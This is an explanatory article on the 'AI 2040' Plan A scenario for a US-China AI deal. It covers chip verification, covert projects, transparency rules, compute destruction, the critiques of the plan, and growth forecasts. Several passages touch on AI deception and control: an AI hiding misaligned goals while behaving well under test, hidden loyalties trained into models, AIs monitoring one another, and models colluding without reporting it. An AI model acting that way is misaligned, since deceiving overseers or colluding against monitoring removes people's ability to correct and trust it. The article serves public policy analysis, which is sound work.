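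Neither figure measures the size of a covert project, because some untraced chips are scrap and others are scattered among private buyers with no connection to a government. The AI Futures Project separately estimated that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With a world total of 280 million H100-equivalents, that is 280,000 to 3.9 million.

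### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a large model on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, because they all adjust the same weights. But copies of a finished model can answer questions separately and send out little more than text. A device that measures or limits the traffic between groups of chips can therefore help rule out a large training run without reading anybody's conversations.

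The difference is smaller in some newer forms of training. A model may spend most of its time attempting practice tasks, which looks much like ordinary use, while the company updates its weights only occasionally. To detect such training, inspectors need to know more about the work being done.

One method is recomputation. The data centre keeps a record of its jobs, and inspectors rerun a small random sample on hardware they trust to see whether they get the same results. If 1% of the recorded jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But recomputation can't detect work that the owner never recorded, so inspectors also have to establish that the records account for all the chips' time.

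The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They could verify some agreements using only existing hardware. Being able to verify rules on how data centres develop and run AI would take a few years of serious effort. One scheme would use purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had verified.

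Engineers are working on the components. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to its weights. They considered confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted while working on it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. They also considered analog sensors, which take physical measurements that are hard to fake with software.

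Both countries have to trust these methods. The host country will worry that a foreign device is stealing model weights, and the inspecting country will worry that the host has tampered with the device. A chip that reports its own location is also vulnerable, because it signs its reports with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts that key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Alexander expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one or two years. In the July interview, Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build the kits that would restrict a data centre to inference, so a government that signed a deal in 2026 would have had to begin with cruder checks. That is a good reason to start with a pause, because inspectors can confirm that a company is doing no training more easily than they can decide whether its training is within the rules.

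### What a covert project could do

AI 2040 estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute a leading company had before the deal, even if the government behind it prepared well. In the branch of the story where China cheats, the project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader worked out from that branch that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what the racing companies in Plan D do in one.

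The main answer is that experiments need chips. Kwa's formula for METR, in which research speed depends on labour and compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If labour has a quarter of the weight and compute has three quarters, speed rises with compute to the power 0.75. A project with a thirtieth of the compute then works at about a thirteenth of the speed, so a takeoff that would otherwise take one year takes about 13. Across the range of weights Kwa considers, the takeoff takes between nine and 20 years.

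This rough calculation fits Alexander's statement that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade". The calculation assumes that the project gets no outside help and has as many good researchers as a leading company, which would be difficult to arrange in secret. The result also depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. With a tenth of a leading company's compute, the same takeoff would last less than six years.

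In AI 2040, other measures would also hold back a covert project. Factories sell new chips only to monitored sites, so the project would struggle to grow. Monitoring of the legal data centres would make it hard to use the best AI systems there for secret research. AI 2040 puts the chance of a covert project reaching top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. It also expects that better monitoring and reliable lie detectors would make governments very confident by 2040 that no such project existed, though nobody has yet invented a lie detector good enough for this.

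AI 2040 says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that. But in the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI has probably taken over AI research by the end of 2027. A deal signed in 2029 would then come too late, because each side could hide AIs that do research as well as chips.

### Algorithms that need less hardware

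Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. If the hardware needed for a given capability halves every year, a thirtyfold shortage of compute disappears in about five years. For the shortage to last a decade, the requirement would have to take at least about two years to halve. The claim that a covert project needs more than ten years therefore depends partly on how well the Consortium can slow algorithmic progress.

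Alexander accepts that this limits how long the deal can last. Training an AI that takes a city-sized data centre today may eventually take only the hardware of a university laboratory. Anyone could then be hiding the few computers needed, and an agreement between governments that don't trust each other would stop working. He thinks there are ways to delay that point with little sacrifice, but that preventing it altogether could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

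A covert project can copy a more efficient algorithm but not a larger training run, so AI 2040 proposes getting most improvements from larger runs and discouraging the search for better algorithms. Companies also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they have to publish them. Discoveries may still happen, however. In one episode, a company makes progress on continual learning, where an AI picks up new skills on the job from little data, and companies and nonprofits all over the world soon notice. AI 2040 says this breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

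Some readers think this weakness could be fatal. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict publication and to keep American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small group is unlikely to find such a method alone.

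AI 2040 also argues that a sudden leap is unlikely, because people have long tried and failed to design AI that works more like a brain. That record is reassuring about human researchers, but less so about the millions of AI systems as good as the best human experts that Plan A would create by 2035. Even if regulators kept those systems away from forbidden research, the systems would still advance neuroscience and mathematics.

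Restricting publication wouldn't solve the problem either. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret. Each would then have to fear misaligned AI enough to hold back even if it believed the other might run it. Governments could sign Plan A with much less conviction, because at the start they can still count each other's chips.

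### What China would gain

AI 2040 expects China to share many of America's worries. In the story, Beijing has been debating job losses, social instability and the danger of a superintelligence that nobody controls. It also fears what the United States might do if it built superintelligence first. China is behind, so it would be better off under an agreement that holds both countries to the same level than if it lost the race.

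In the scenario, the United States and China raise the limit on AI capability at the same time, but they agree to unequal shares of compute and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. China would have AI as capable as America's but little more than half as much computing power to run it. That might still be better for China than defeat.

The deal could fail if it leaves either country at any lasting disadvantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Other critics doubt that any deal would be acceptable to both sides, because they expect the United States to insist on staying ahead. Threats could make refusal more expensive for China, but they could also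 convince it that the United States wants to keep it down, which is how Plan B begins.

China could also sign the deal and cheat. The AI Futures Project argues that this wouldn't be worthwhile, because a covert project has less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and moving fast enough to win. One reader replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so cheating would benefit China even if the covert project failed. That reply is sound, and a 10% chance of lasting dominance might also tempt a government if the punishment for getting caught were mild.

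But the same reasoning makes China more likely to sign, and AI 2040 designs the deal on the assumption that each side would cheat if it could. The reader's point makes inspections more important without showing that the deal would fail.

China would need the same assurance about America, and might find it harder to get. American companies have the leading models, so a given number of hidden chips could be more dangerous in American hands.

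### What America would gain

An enforced tie would require the United States to give up its lead, which AI 2040 argues is dangerous to America itself. Kokotajlo compares the deal with the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which the stronger power also restrained itself. He says a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode on it by accident, whereas AI built under current conditions is more likely than not to turn on its makers. An American president who believed this would want to slow down for the country's own safety, but one who didn't would see little reason to let Chinese inspectors in.

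Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the American side of the story, though AI 2040 does argue for the Chinese side.

Public opinion might push a president some way towards such a deal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of American adults, including majorities of every party, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. But people who want slower AI may not want Chinese officials in American data centres, and josefely's aim is to explain to supporters of a slowdown how hard it would be to achieve.

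Kokotajlo expects the deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a treaty that two leaders sign and take home. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, working out the details as they went. The wartime allies managed to plan a war together even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, so close cooperation doesn't require trust. But they faced an obvious enemy, whereas many officials still doubt that superintelligence is a danger.

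### How far the talks of 2026 have gone

By the autumn of 2026, the two governments were at least discussing the subject. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (14 September 2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' coming meeting. Its full title also leaves open the possibility that the two men will slow AI down.

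After that summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

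Neither country has agreed to declare its chips, pause training or admit the other's inspectors, as both do in the first year of Plan A. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report. A promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because it concerns what happens inside a command centre rather than how many chips a country owns.

The dialogue could still become useful. IFP recommends that Washington use it to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Researchers from the two countries have begun similar work outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie.

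Some of the preparation doesn't require China's consent. In its September summary for policymakers, which Hamamoto describes, the AI Futures Project asks the US government to start tracking compute, enforce its existing export controls and fund research on verification. The government could do all three before deciding whether to offer China a deal.

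## Plan A: how AI is developed between 2030 and 2040

The training pause that opens Plan A lasts about six months. In 2030 the Consortium lets companies train new models again under four principles, which Kokotajlo listed for 80,000 Hours: buy time, make research totally transparent, spread AI broadly and keep progress reversible. He said slow, open research allows other companies to catch up. Progress is kept reversible because a decade of slow progress creates its own danger.

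### Buying time

The Consortium forbids an intelligence explosion. Companies may improve their AI every year, but may not let it speed up its own development as fast as their chips allow. In Hamamoto's summary, the delay is necessary because people will need years to learn how to judge whether an AI can be trusted and what rules superintelligence should follow.

American and Chinese regulators together set the pace of AI development. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the scenario's supplement on openness, they would have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous for now, which algorithms to allow, and which safety research is worth doing even though it also makes AI more capable. One hard case is a new design that is easier for people to interpret but also more powerful, because it learns from less data.

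*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from a reader broadly in favour of open research, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. The plan describes at length how each government would see what the other is doing with its chips. But if Washington thinks a new design is safe and Beijing doesn't, being able to see each other's work won't settle the disagreement. This is a serious gap because the plan calls for governments to slow down whenever necessary, and somebody has to judge when that is.

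### What companies publish and what stays secret

The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. R&D data centres train models and run experiments. This work could drive an intelligence explosion, so total research transparency applies to these data centres. Technology companies still own and operate them, next to one another on shared campuses. American and Chinese monitors make sure every company's machines log their activity.

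| Where the information goes | What it includes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal database | Model weights, the model's internal activity, and some training data and settings | No human, including the company's own researchers |
| Transparent internal database | Everything else, such as code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning | Researchers on the campus, and outsiders on request |
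| Public database | A record of everything that enters or leaves the R&D data centre | Everyone |

Outgoing traffic can't exceed about one megabyte a second. People bid for a share of this bandwidth, and a free online archive receives a copy of whatever they take out. That speed is enough for code and reports but very slow for model weights. A ten-terabyte model would need the whole channel for almost four months, in public view.

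Anyone can also buy computing time in an R&D data centre and use it much as the company's own staff do. An academic could run an experiment on a half-trained model, or pay an AI to read the internal records and report on some area of research.

Customers keep more privacy, but how much depends on how they use AI. For legal work or conversation, they can choose a service that stores nothing, provided the model is behind the frontier. They must accept logging if they use AI to build robots or chips, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI that does AI research must stay inside the R&D data centres under the strictest controls.

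*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, quotes two reasons for keeping model weights secret. First, a covert project that obtained a top-expert-level model could move very quickly, since only two months separate that level from superintelligence on the default path. Second, anyone who has the weights can easily undo the training companies use to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

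### How openness exposes hidden loyalties

A company could train a model to favour its chief executive or a political party without telling the people who use it. Developers already have to train values into a model through a complicated process, so they could hide a loyalty just by not disclosing part of that process. The code and records from training are much easier to read than the finished weights, which nobody can read like a document.

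Requiring a company to publish those records lets rivals, academics and foreign monitors compare what it did with what it told the public. The records would also expose a government that ordered the company to build a loyalty into its AI, unless Washington and Beijing agreed to hide it. Official auditors working in private would be a weaker safeguard, because they might be too busy to notice a bias or might share it.

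The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* claims that openness "basically kills this threat", which is too strong. In the comments under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (July 2026), a co-author conceded that most of the training data would sit in the opaque database, where only AI systems could check it. A developer could plant the loyalty in that data, and people would then depend on other AIs to find it. A reader in the same discussion said he would rather have the weights than the code and data, because researchers have more techniques for examining weights. Plan A partly meets this request by letting outsiders pay to run experiments on a model without holding a copy.

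### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI companies from outside for METR, thinks this degree of openness would make governing alignment radically simpler. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which she published on Planned Obsolescence, draws on the months she had just spent on METR's report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models.

METR had to work out in advance what argument it wanted to make, then show that each question had an obvious connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a model could think in a machine language instead of English, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend told Cotra this was like checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever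 they chose. For months only a tiny group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and once more people saw it, they raised many points the group had missed.

Under total research transparency, outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter. Enforcement would also be easier, because regulators wouldn't need to write a rule for every case. Researchers at competing companies would see when someone was violating the spirit of a rule and would have good reason to say so.

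Openness would also change companies' incentives. Many researchers agree that AI is safer when it reasons in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to study unreadable alternatives in case a rival develops one first. If companies could see that their rivals weren't working on these alternatives, they would have less reason to do so themselves. A company that developed one anyway would make its own models harder to monitor and would have to share any advantage immediately.

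Cotra doubts governments will go this far. They would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, which METR is already trying to develop. A co-author of the scenario has since said that the plan would also work with less than total transparency. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but private audits would bring back some of the problems METR ran into.

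### Openness against security

The authors compared total transparency with two more secretive systems and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under each.

| System | How it works | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public can see nearly all research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a secure site and can go home, while auditors publish redacted reports | About 47% |
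| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside and can't send information out | About 14% |

AI 2040 calls these estimates very rough and notes that its writers aren't security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which the plan keeps secret. The figure for filtered transparency is high because people can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it. If the guesses are about right, choosing full openness over filtered transparency raises the figure by 20 percentage points. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and it thinks regulators would make fewer mistakes if everyone could examine the evidence.

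AI 2040 describes another drawback of requiring companies to publish every result, which it calls safety theatre. A company might avoid tests that could embarrass it, such as a search for bad behaviour in its own models. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see the results.

A reader of the launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, raised the more basic problem that total transparency partly conflicts with protecting AI research from hackers, and there are good arguments for both. When people are this unsure, he argued, they should choose policies they can change later, and nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. He is right, which is awkward for a plan that has reversibility as one of its principles. Governments could begin with filtered transparency and open up further if it worked, but they couldn't undo total transparency. The plan's main protection against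 leaks is to discourage companies from discovering new algorithms.

### Why dozens of companies catch up

In 2026, a leading AI company stays ahead partly because its rivals don't know how it trains its models. Under Plan A, rivals can read how those models are trained. Regulators also hold back frontier development, which makes it easier for a company two years behind to catch up. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier as a result.

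The aim is to stop anyone from gaining lasting control through AI. If a government filled its country's chatbots with propaganda, citizens might be able to switch to a foreign one. Companies with equally good models would also have to compete for customers, perhaps by giving them more control over the AI they use. Kokotajlo compares the result to food, where there are many equivalent products and labels list the ingredients.

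Published algorithms aren't enough to make this happen, because a follower also needs chips and good training data, and the data is largely secret. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who works for an AI company, cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that algorithms have mattered less, relative to computing power, since about 2018. Whether a company in Brazil or India can catch up would therefore depend heavily on how the Consortium divides the world's computing power.

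### Larger computers instead of better algorithms

A company can make AI more capable by training it with more compute or by finding a better algorithm. The Consortium steers companies towards more compute, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Large models may also be easier to supervise. With enough compute, a company can get high performance from a model that reasons in readable text, instead of relying on a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in a form people can't read.

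But the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past algorithmic improvements helped more when companies used more compute. It treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms won't work unless governments limit compute too. Plan A instead lets compute grow enormously, so methods already public in 2030 could become much more useful by 2035 even if no one invents anything new.

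The new chips would also be available for a race if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo wants the world to return roughly to where it stood before the deal if that happens, which would require eliminating the data centres built since then.

### Data centres as hostages

In the 2034 chapter, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each country can easily attack the other's. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces will immediately move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China will destroy its own machines to keep the United States from taking them. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. In return for hosting, Canada and Mongolia get payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy.

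The location matters because attacking a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power's own territory. A data centre in a third country is a less dangerous target, and its owner can destroy it without killing anyone. As a further safeguard, the chips stop working unless the rival country keeps authorising them. The arrangement also doesn't threaten the reserve each country keeps, which is about the size of its pre-deal stock.

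Dan Hendrycks, who had proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025, complained under the launch post that the scenario didn't mention his work, although he had raised this with the group before publication. Krier called the idea absurd and asked whether the rest of the world would just watch. In the scenario, the two hosts agree and are paid. But Mongolia would be accepting a target that its much larger neighbour had promised to destroy, and it might not feel free to refuse.

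### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares Plan A to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study the fire from. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 speeds up as follows.

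| If the deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

The fivefold estimate is close to the result of Kwa's model for METR, in which ten times as many chips make research 5.6 times as fast if compute gets three quarters of the weight. The last row is probably too extreme, since some steps in AI research take time no matter how many chips a company has. But even an explosion lasting a few weeks would leave governments almost no time to react.

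Algorithms as well as chips could contribute to an intelligence explosion. The Consortium bans some algorithms as too dangerous, but only after companies have published them, so anyone willing to break the ban could use them immediately. Plan A also helps dozens of companies catch up, so more of them would be able to start an explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

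How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already was. Someone who thinks the race would almost certainly kill everyone would see a faster one as hardly worse. Davidson considers the opposite case, in which a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A would then remove the shortage and could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

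Compute destruction is supposed to deal with this, but Davidson doubts that it would. The other side would have to detect cheating and respond within days, perhaps less. Deciding where to put data centres also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe put some of its data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's, neither America nor China could stop a European breakout alone, and each would have to trust the other to destroy the data centres within its reach.

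Davidson worries most that a government wouldn't go through with enforcing the deal. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in the nuclear stand-off, but here it would stop China from destroying America's data centres if America cheated. The factories that make chips and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, so enforcement would wreck most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied Washington into removing export controls on its chips. The pressure against enforcing the deal would be far greater.

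China would have a further reason to hesitate to enforce the deal against an American violation. By 2040 it has a little over half as much compute as America, but its protected reserves hold only a tenth as much as America's, so enforcement would leave it much further behind. This would make American threats more believable than Chinese ones, which is a problem for China because it joined the deal partly for protection against America.

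Davidson suggests fixing this by letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would give AI enormous and irreversible power years before the plan says people can trust it, and a single false alarm could be ruinous.

According to hardlyworking1, Larsen, who led the project, thinks building the data centres is right only if three conditions hold: fast growth brings large benefits, as it does if covert projects are a serious threat; verification is reliable; and compute destruction is reliable. If any of these fails, the argument for building fails too. Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that compute destruction would be reliable, and the group itself expects this backstop to matter. It estimates about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, a figure Friedman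 cites.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. He isn't sure that this is safer, but he thinks it is the better place to start, because governments could build more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. That argument is persuasive for hardware but weaker for algorithms, which would leak to covert projects in the meantime and which nobody could recall. Davidson admits that leaks are a big drawback and suggests favouring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute.

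He also thinks China could end up dominant if the deal brought it close to American levels and then failed. He would regard that as dire, but he still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Krier's critique and the authors' reply

The most important of Krier's nine objections to the plan is about government power. He argues that governments have committed most of the worst abuses in history, and that Plan A gives them "the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He says the plan's inspections would catch a country breaking the deal but would do little to stop a government from misusing its new powers at home.

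*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, published on 14 July, argues that the American government can already look inside data centres and that a president can already commandeer a company or block a model's export. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see what the American government sees. A reader replied that using such powers now does a president serious political damage, and that the courts might intervene. In a later comment, one of the authors accepted that the plan gives governments a larger role than they have today, and that this is a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to behave badly. Openness would make abuses easier to notice, but someone would still need the power to stop them.

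Krier also mocked the idea that the Chinese public would see what its regulators were doing and why. The reply defends China's reasons for joining but doesn't answer this objection. American monitors could check the machines in a Chinese data centre, but they couldn't make Chinese officials explain their decisions to Chinese citizens.

Krier says that forcing companies to publish their algorithms will discourage them from finding more, and that trying to spread AI by capping its progress is like presenting rent control as a way to supply housing. The authors reply that they want companies to find fewer algorithms, but the publication rule could also discourage work that they do want. hardlyworking1, who likes the plan, thinks the authors say far too little about why a company would pay for safety research, even though the whole plan depends on solving alignment.

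Krier prefers trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. AI 2040 says that ten extra years would allow more trial and error than any of its other plans. This is true of experiments on AI systems, but governments would have less freedom to experiment with policy, because published algorithms can't become secret again and data centres all over the world would be hard to dismantle.

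The reply began with a list of "false representations" by Krier. Readers objected that several were ordinary disagreements, and one called the whole piece too angry. Two days after publication, the authors softened the tone and removed two items from the list. One was Krier's claim that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit and would cap compute and robots. The other was his remark that the plan felt like a more detailed version of what he had been hearing from AI safety groups for nearly a decade. The authors still consider both misleading. The first is a hostile description of a real part of the plan, in which American and Chinese regulators would ban some research and limit the number of chips.

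One author thinks the argument depends on whether superintelligence is real, but a reader objected that he believed in it and was still sceptical of the plan. Krier disputes that superintelligence would be a single being with drives of its own, or that it would arrive in a sudden leap. The AI Futures Project says it expects neither. Its scenario has many AIs with different goals, and it expects even an intelligence explosion to be smooth and to take months or years. If Krier is right that societies can adapt as they go, Plan A gives governments dangerous powers for little benefit, but if he is wrong, nobody may be able to correct the first big mistake.

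### The pause in 2035

From 2030 to 2035, companies raise the capability of AI in steps until it matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field. The Consortium then stops any further increase. AI 2040 sets the limit there to get the most capable AI that people can still control. Krier had argued that pausing at GPT-2, an early and very limited OpenAI model, would have taught researchers much less than continuing did. AI 2040 agrees and gives this as its reason for pausing late.

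Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how researchers would use the time:

1. They set independently trained AIs to monitor one another, while other teams keep trying to defeat the safeguards. This lets people get useful work from AI that they don't yet trust.
2. They use better data, new training methods and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to make top-expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative. They can't yet guarantee that it will stay that way in every situation.
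3. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, perhaps thinking much faster than humans.
4. They use the results to build AI that people can thoroughly understand or even prove safe.

If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the scenario, however, alignment has become a science by 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039.

Some people doubt that the world would get that far. A reader discussing Mowshowitz's survey of reactions wrote that "a million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event", referring to the mathematician John von Neumann. He expected people to lose control of so many brilliant AIs however carefully governments regulated them. The best answer is that the AIs would come from many companies and would watch one another, so a takeover would require models with different goals to conspire without any of them reporting it. But this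 safeguard requires the models to be truly different. If all the companies copy the same published methods, their models may share the same faults, so openness could weaken the safeguard that the pause relies on.

### The handover in 2040

In 2040 regulators begin to relax the limits. People give AI systems control of more and more institutions and equipment, until people could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. Companies then scale up carefully to superintelligence. Richard Ngo, who advised on the scenario, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says he and its authors would too.

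By then AI will have behaved well for years, but that is limited evidence that it can be trusted. An AI hiding the wrong goals, as Kokotajlo fears, would behave just as well as a trustworthy one throughout the pause. However often people tested it while they could still switch it off, they might never learn what it would do once they couldn't.

So they would need to know why the AI behaves well. In the scenario, that knowledge takes the form of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an AI won't cause a disaster. Early safety cases, which rely on people's ability to contain the AI, start to fail during the 2030s. Later ones supposedly show that the AIs can't have been lying all along. As Westover pointed out, nobody could make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model in 2026. AI 2040 bets that years of open research will change this.

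AI would do most of that research, so people would depend on systems they didn't fully trust to explain how those systems could be trusted. Mathematical proofs would help, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But a proof covers only a property that someone has defined, and "wants what is good for people" is very hard to define.

The AI would also need good judgement. For example, the scenario's rules for settling space ban torture and slavery, and it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what those words should cover. Under *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors agreed that making AI wise enough for such questions might be very difficult and wouldn't happen by default, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully. The group's most detailed account of the handover is in a supplement on alignment, which assumes the much shorter delay of Plan C.

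Regulators who weren't convinced could extend the pause for as long as the deal lasted. But the deal might collapse in any year they waited, and the world would then have far more chips than when the deal began. They might therefore approve the handover on evidence they would reject if they felt free to wait.

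## Plan A: growth, jobs and the citizen's dividend

Plan A limits how capable AI becomes but lets companies run enormous numbers of copies of it. In the scenario, economic growth after inflation reaches about 50% in 2032, compared with the American economy's usual rate of about 3% a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reported that Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan anyone had yet spelled out in detail.

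### Why the economy speeds up

A country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. An economy with a fixed workforce gets less and less from each extra machine, just as a bakery that buys a second oven but keeps one baker won't sell twice as much bread. In *AI 2040*, factories can make workers as well as machines, so the workforce is no longer fixed.

Kokotajlo described these workers to 80,000 Hours as an artificial population that does what human experts do, but faster and more cheaply. It grows as fast as factories produce chips and robots, and he estimates that it doubles once or twice a year. AI takes over desk work first, then robots take on physical work, including building more chips and robots. At first the artificial population is too small to affect economic growth much, but once it outgrows the human workforce, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate.

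By Hamamoto's account, AI and robots do about 20% of all labour by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. If people kept working as much as before, total labour would be a quarter higher by 2032 and nearly seven times its original level by 2035. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, companies in 2033 are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed, which is equivalent to the working time of five billion people with 40-hour weeks.

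Growth compounds because owners reinvest what the machines produce. When labour is no longer scarce, a simple textbook equation describes the result:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − share of equipment that wears out

If people reinvest half of everything they produce and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, each dollar of equipment must produce $1.20 of output a year for the economy to grow 50% a year. The equipment would then pay for itself in ten months. In today's American economy, a dollar of capital produces about a third of a dollar a year.

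*The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some support for such speeds. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The essay tentatively estimates that a stock of robots able to build more robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if AI did the thinking. Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself, so the estimate hasn't been tested directly.

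Economists have discussed this kind of feedback for years. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. It notes that world growth sped up greatly over 10,000 years, as more output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. An artificial workforce would restore the loop. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that growth then accelerates in standard models, because doubling all the inputs also produces new ideas and so more than doubles output.

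Output growing 50% a year doubles in about 1.7 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5), compared with 23 years at 3%. In the story, governments become so worried about the upheaval that they limit growth to about one doubling a year.

### The current figures

The AI Futures Project has revised some of these numbers, and press coverage mixes several versions. All dollar amounts below are per adult per year, and the latest figures are in 2025 prices.

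| Figure | Text as of October 2026 | Accounts from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real growth | About 50% in 2032 | About 85% by 2032–33 (80,000 Hours) |
| Americans in work | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 | 8% in 2036–37 (80,000 Hours) |
| First citizen's dividend | $45,000 in 2032 | $25,000 in 2033 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Dividend in 2035 | About $1 million | $1.6 million (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Income floor in 2040 | $10 million | $10 million (Benzinga) |
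| Average payment abroad | $1,200 in 2032, $9,000 in 2035 | $1,200 at first, $10,000 in 2035 (Benzinga) |

Benzinga reported the $45,000 and $1 million dividends within days of the launch, so Alexander probably took his figures from a draft. The two growth rates may not conflict, since the higher one could be for 2033. But the employment forecast seems to have changed, because a falling rate can't be 8% in 2037 and 17% in 2038.

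### Chips and electricity

Plan A requires the world's stock of chips to grow 214-fold, from about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 to 60 billion in 2034, multiplying by about 2.9 each year. The deal's first-year threshold for tracking compute implies the 2029 figure.

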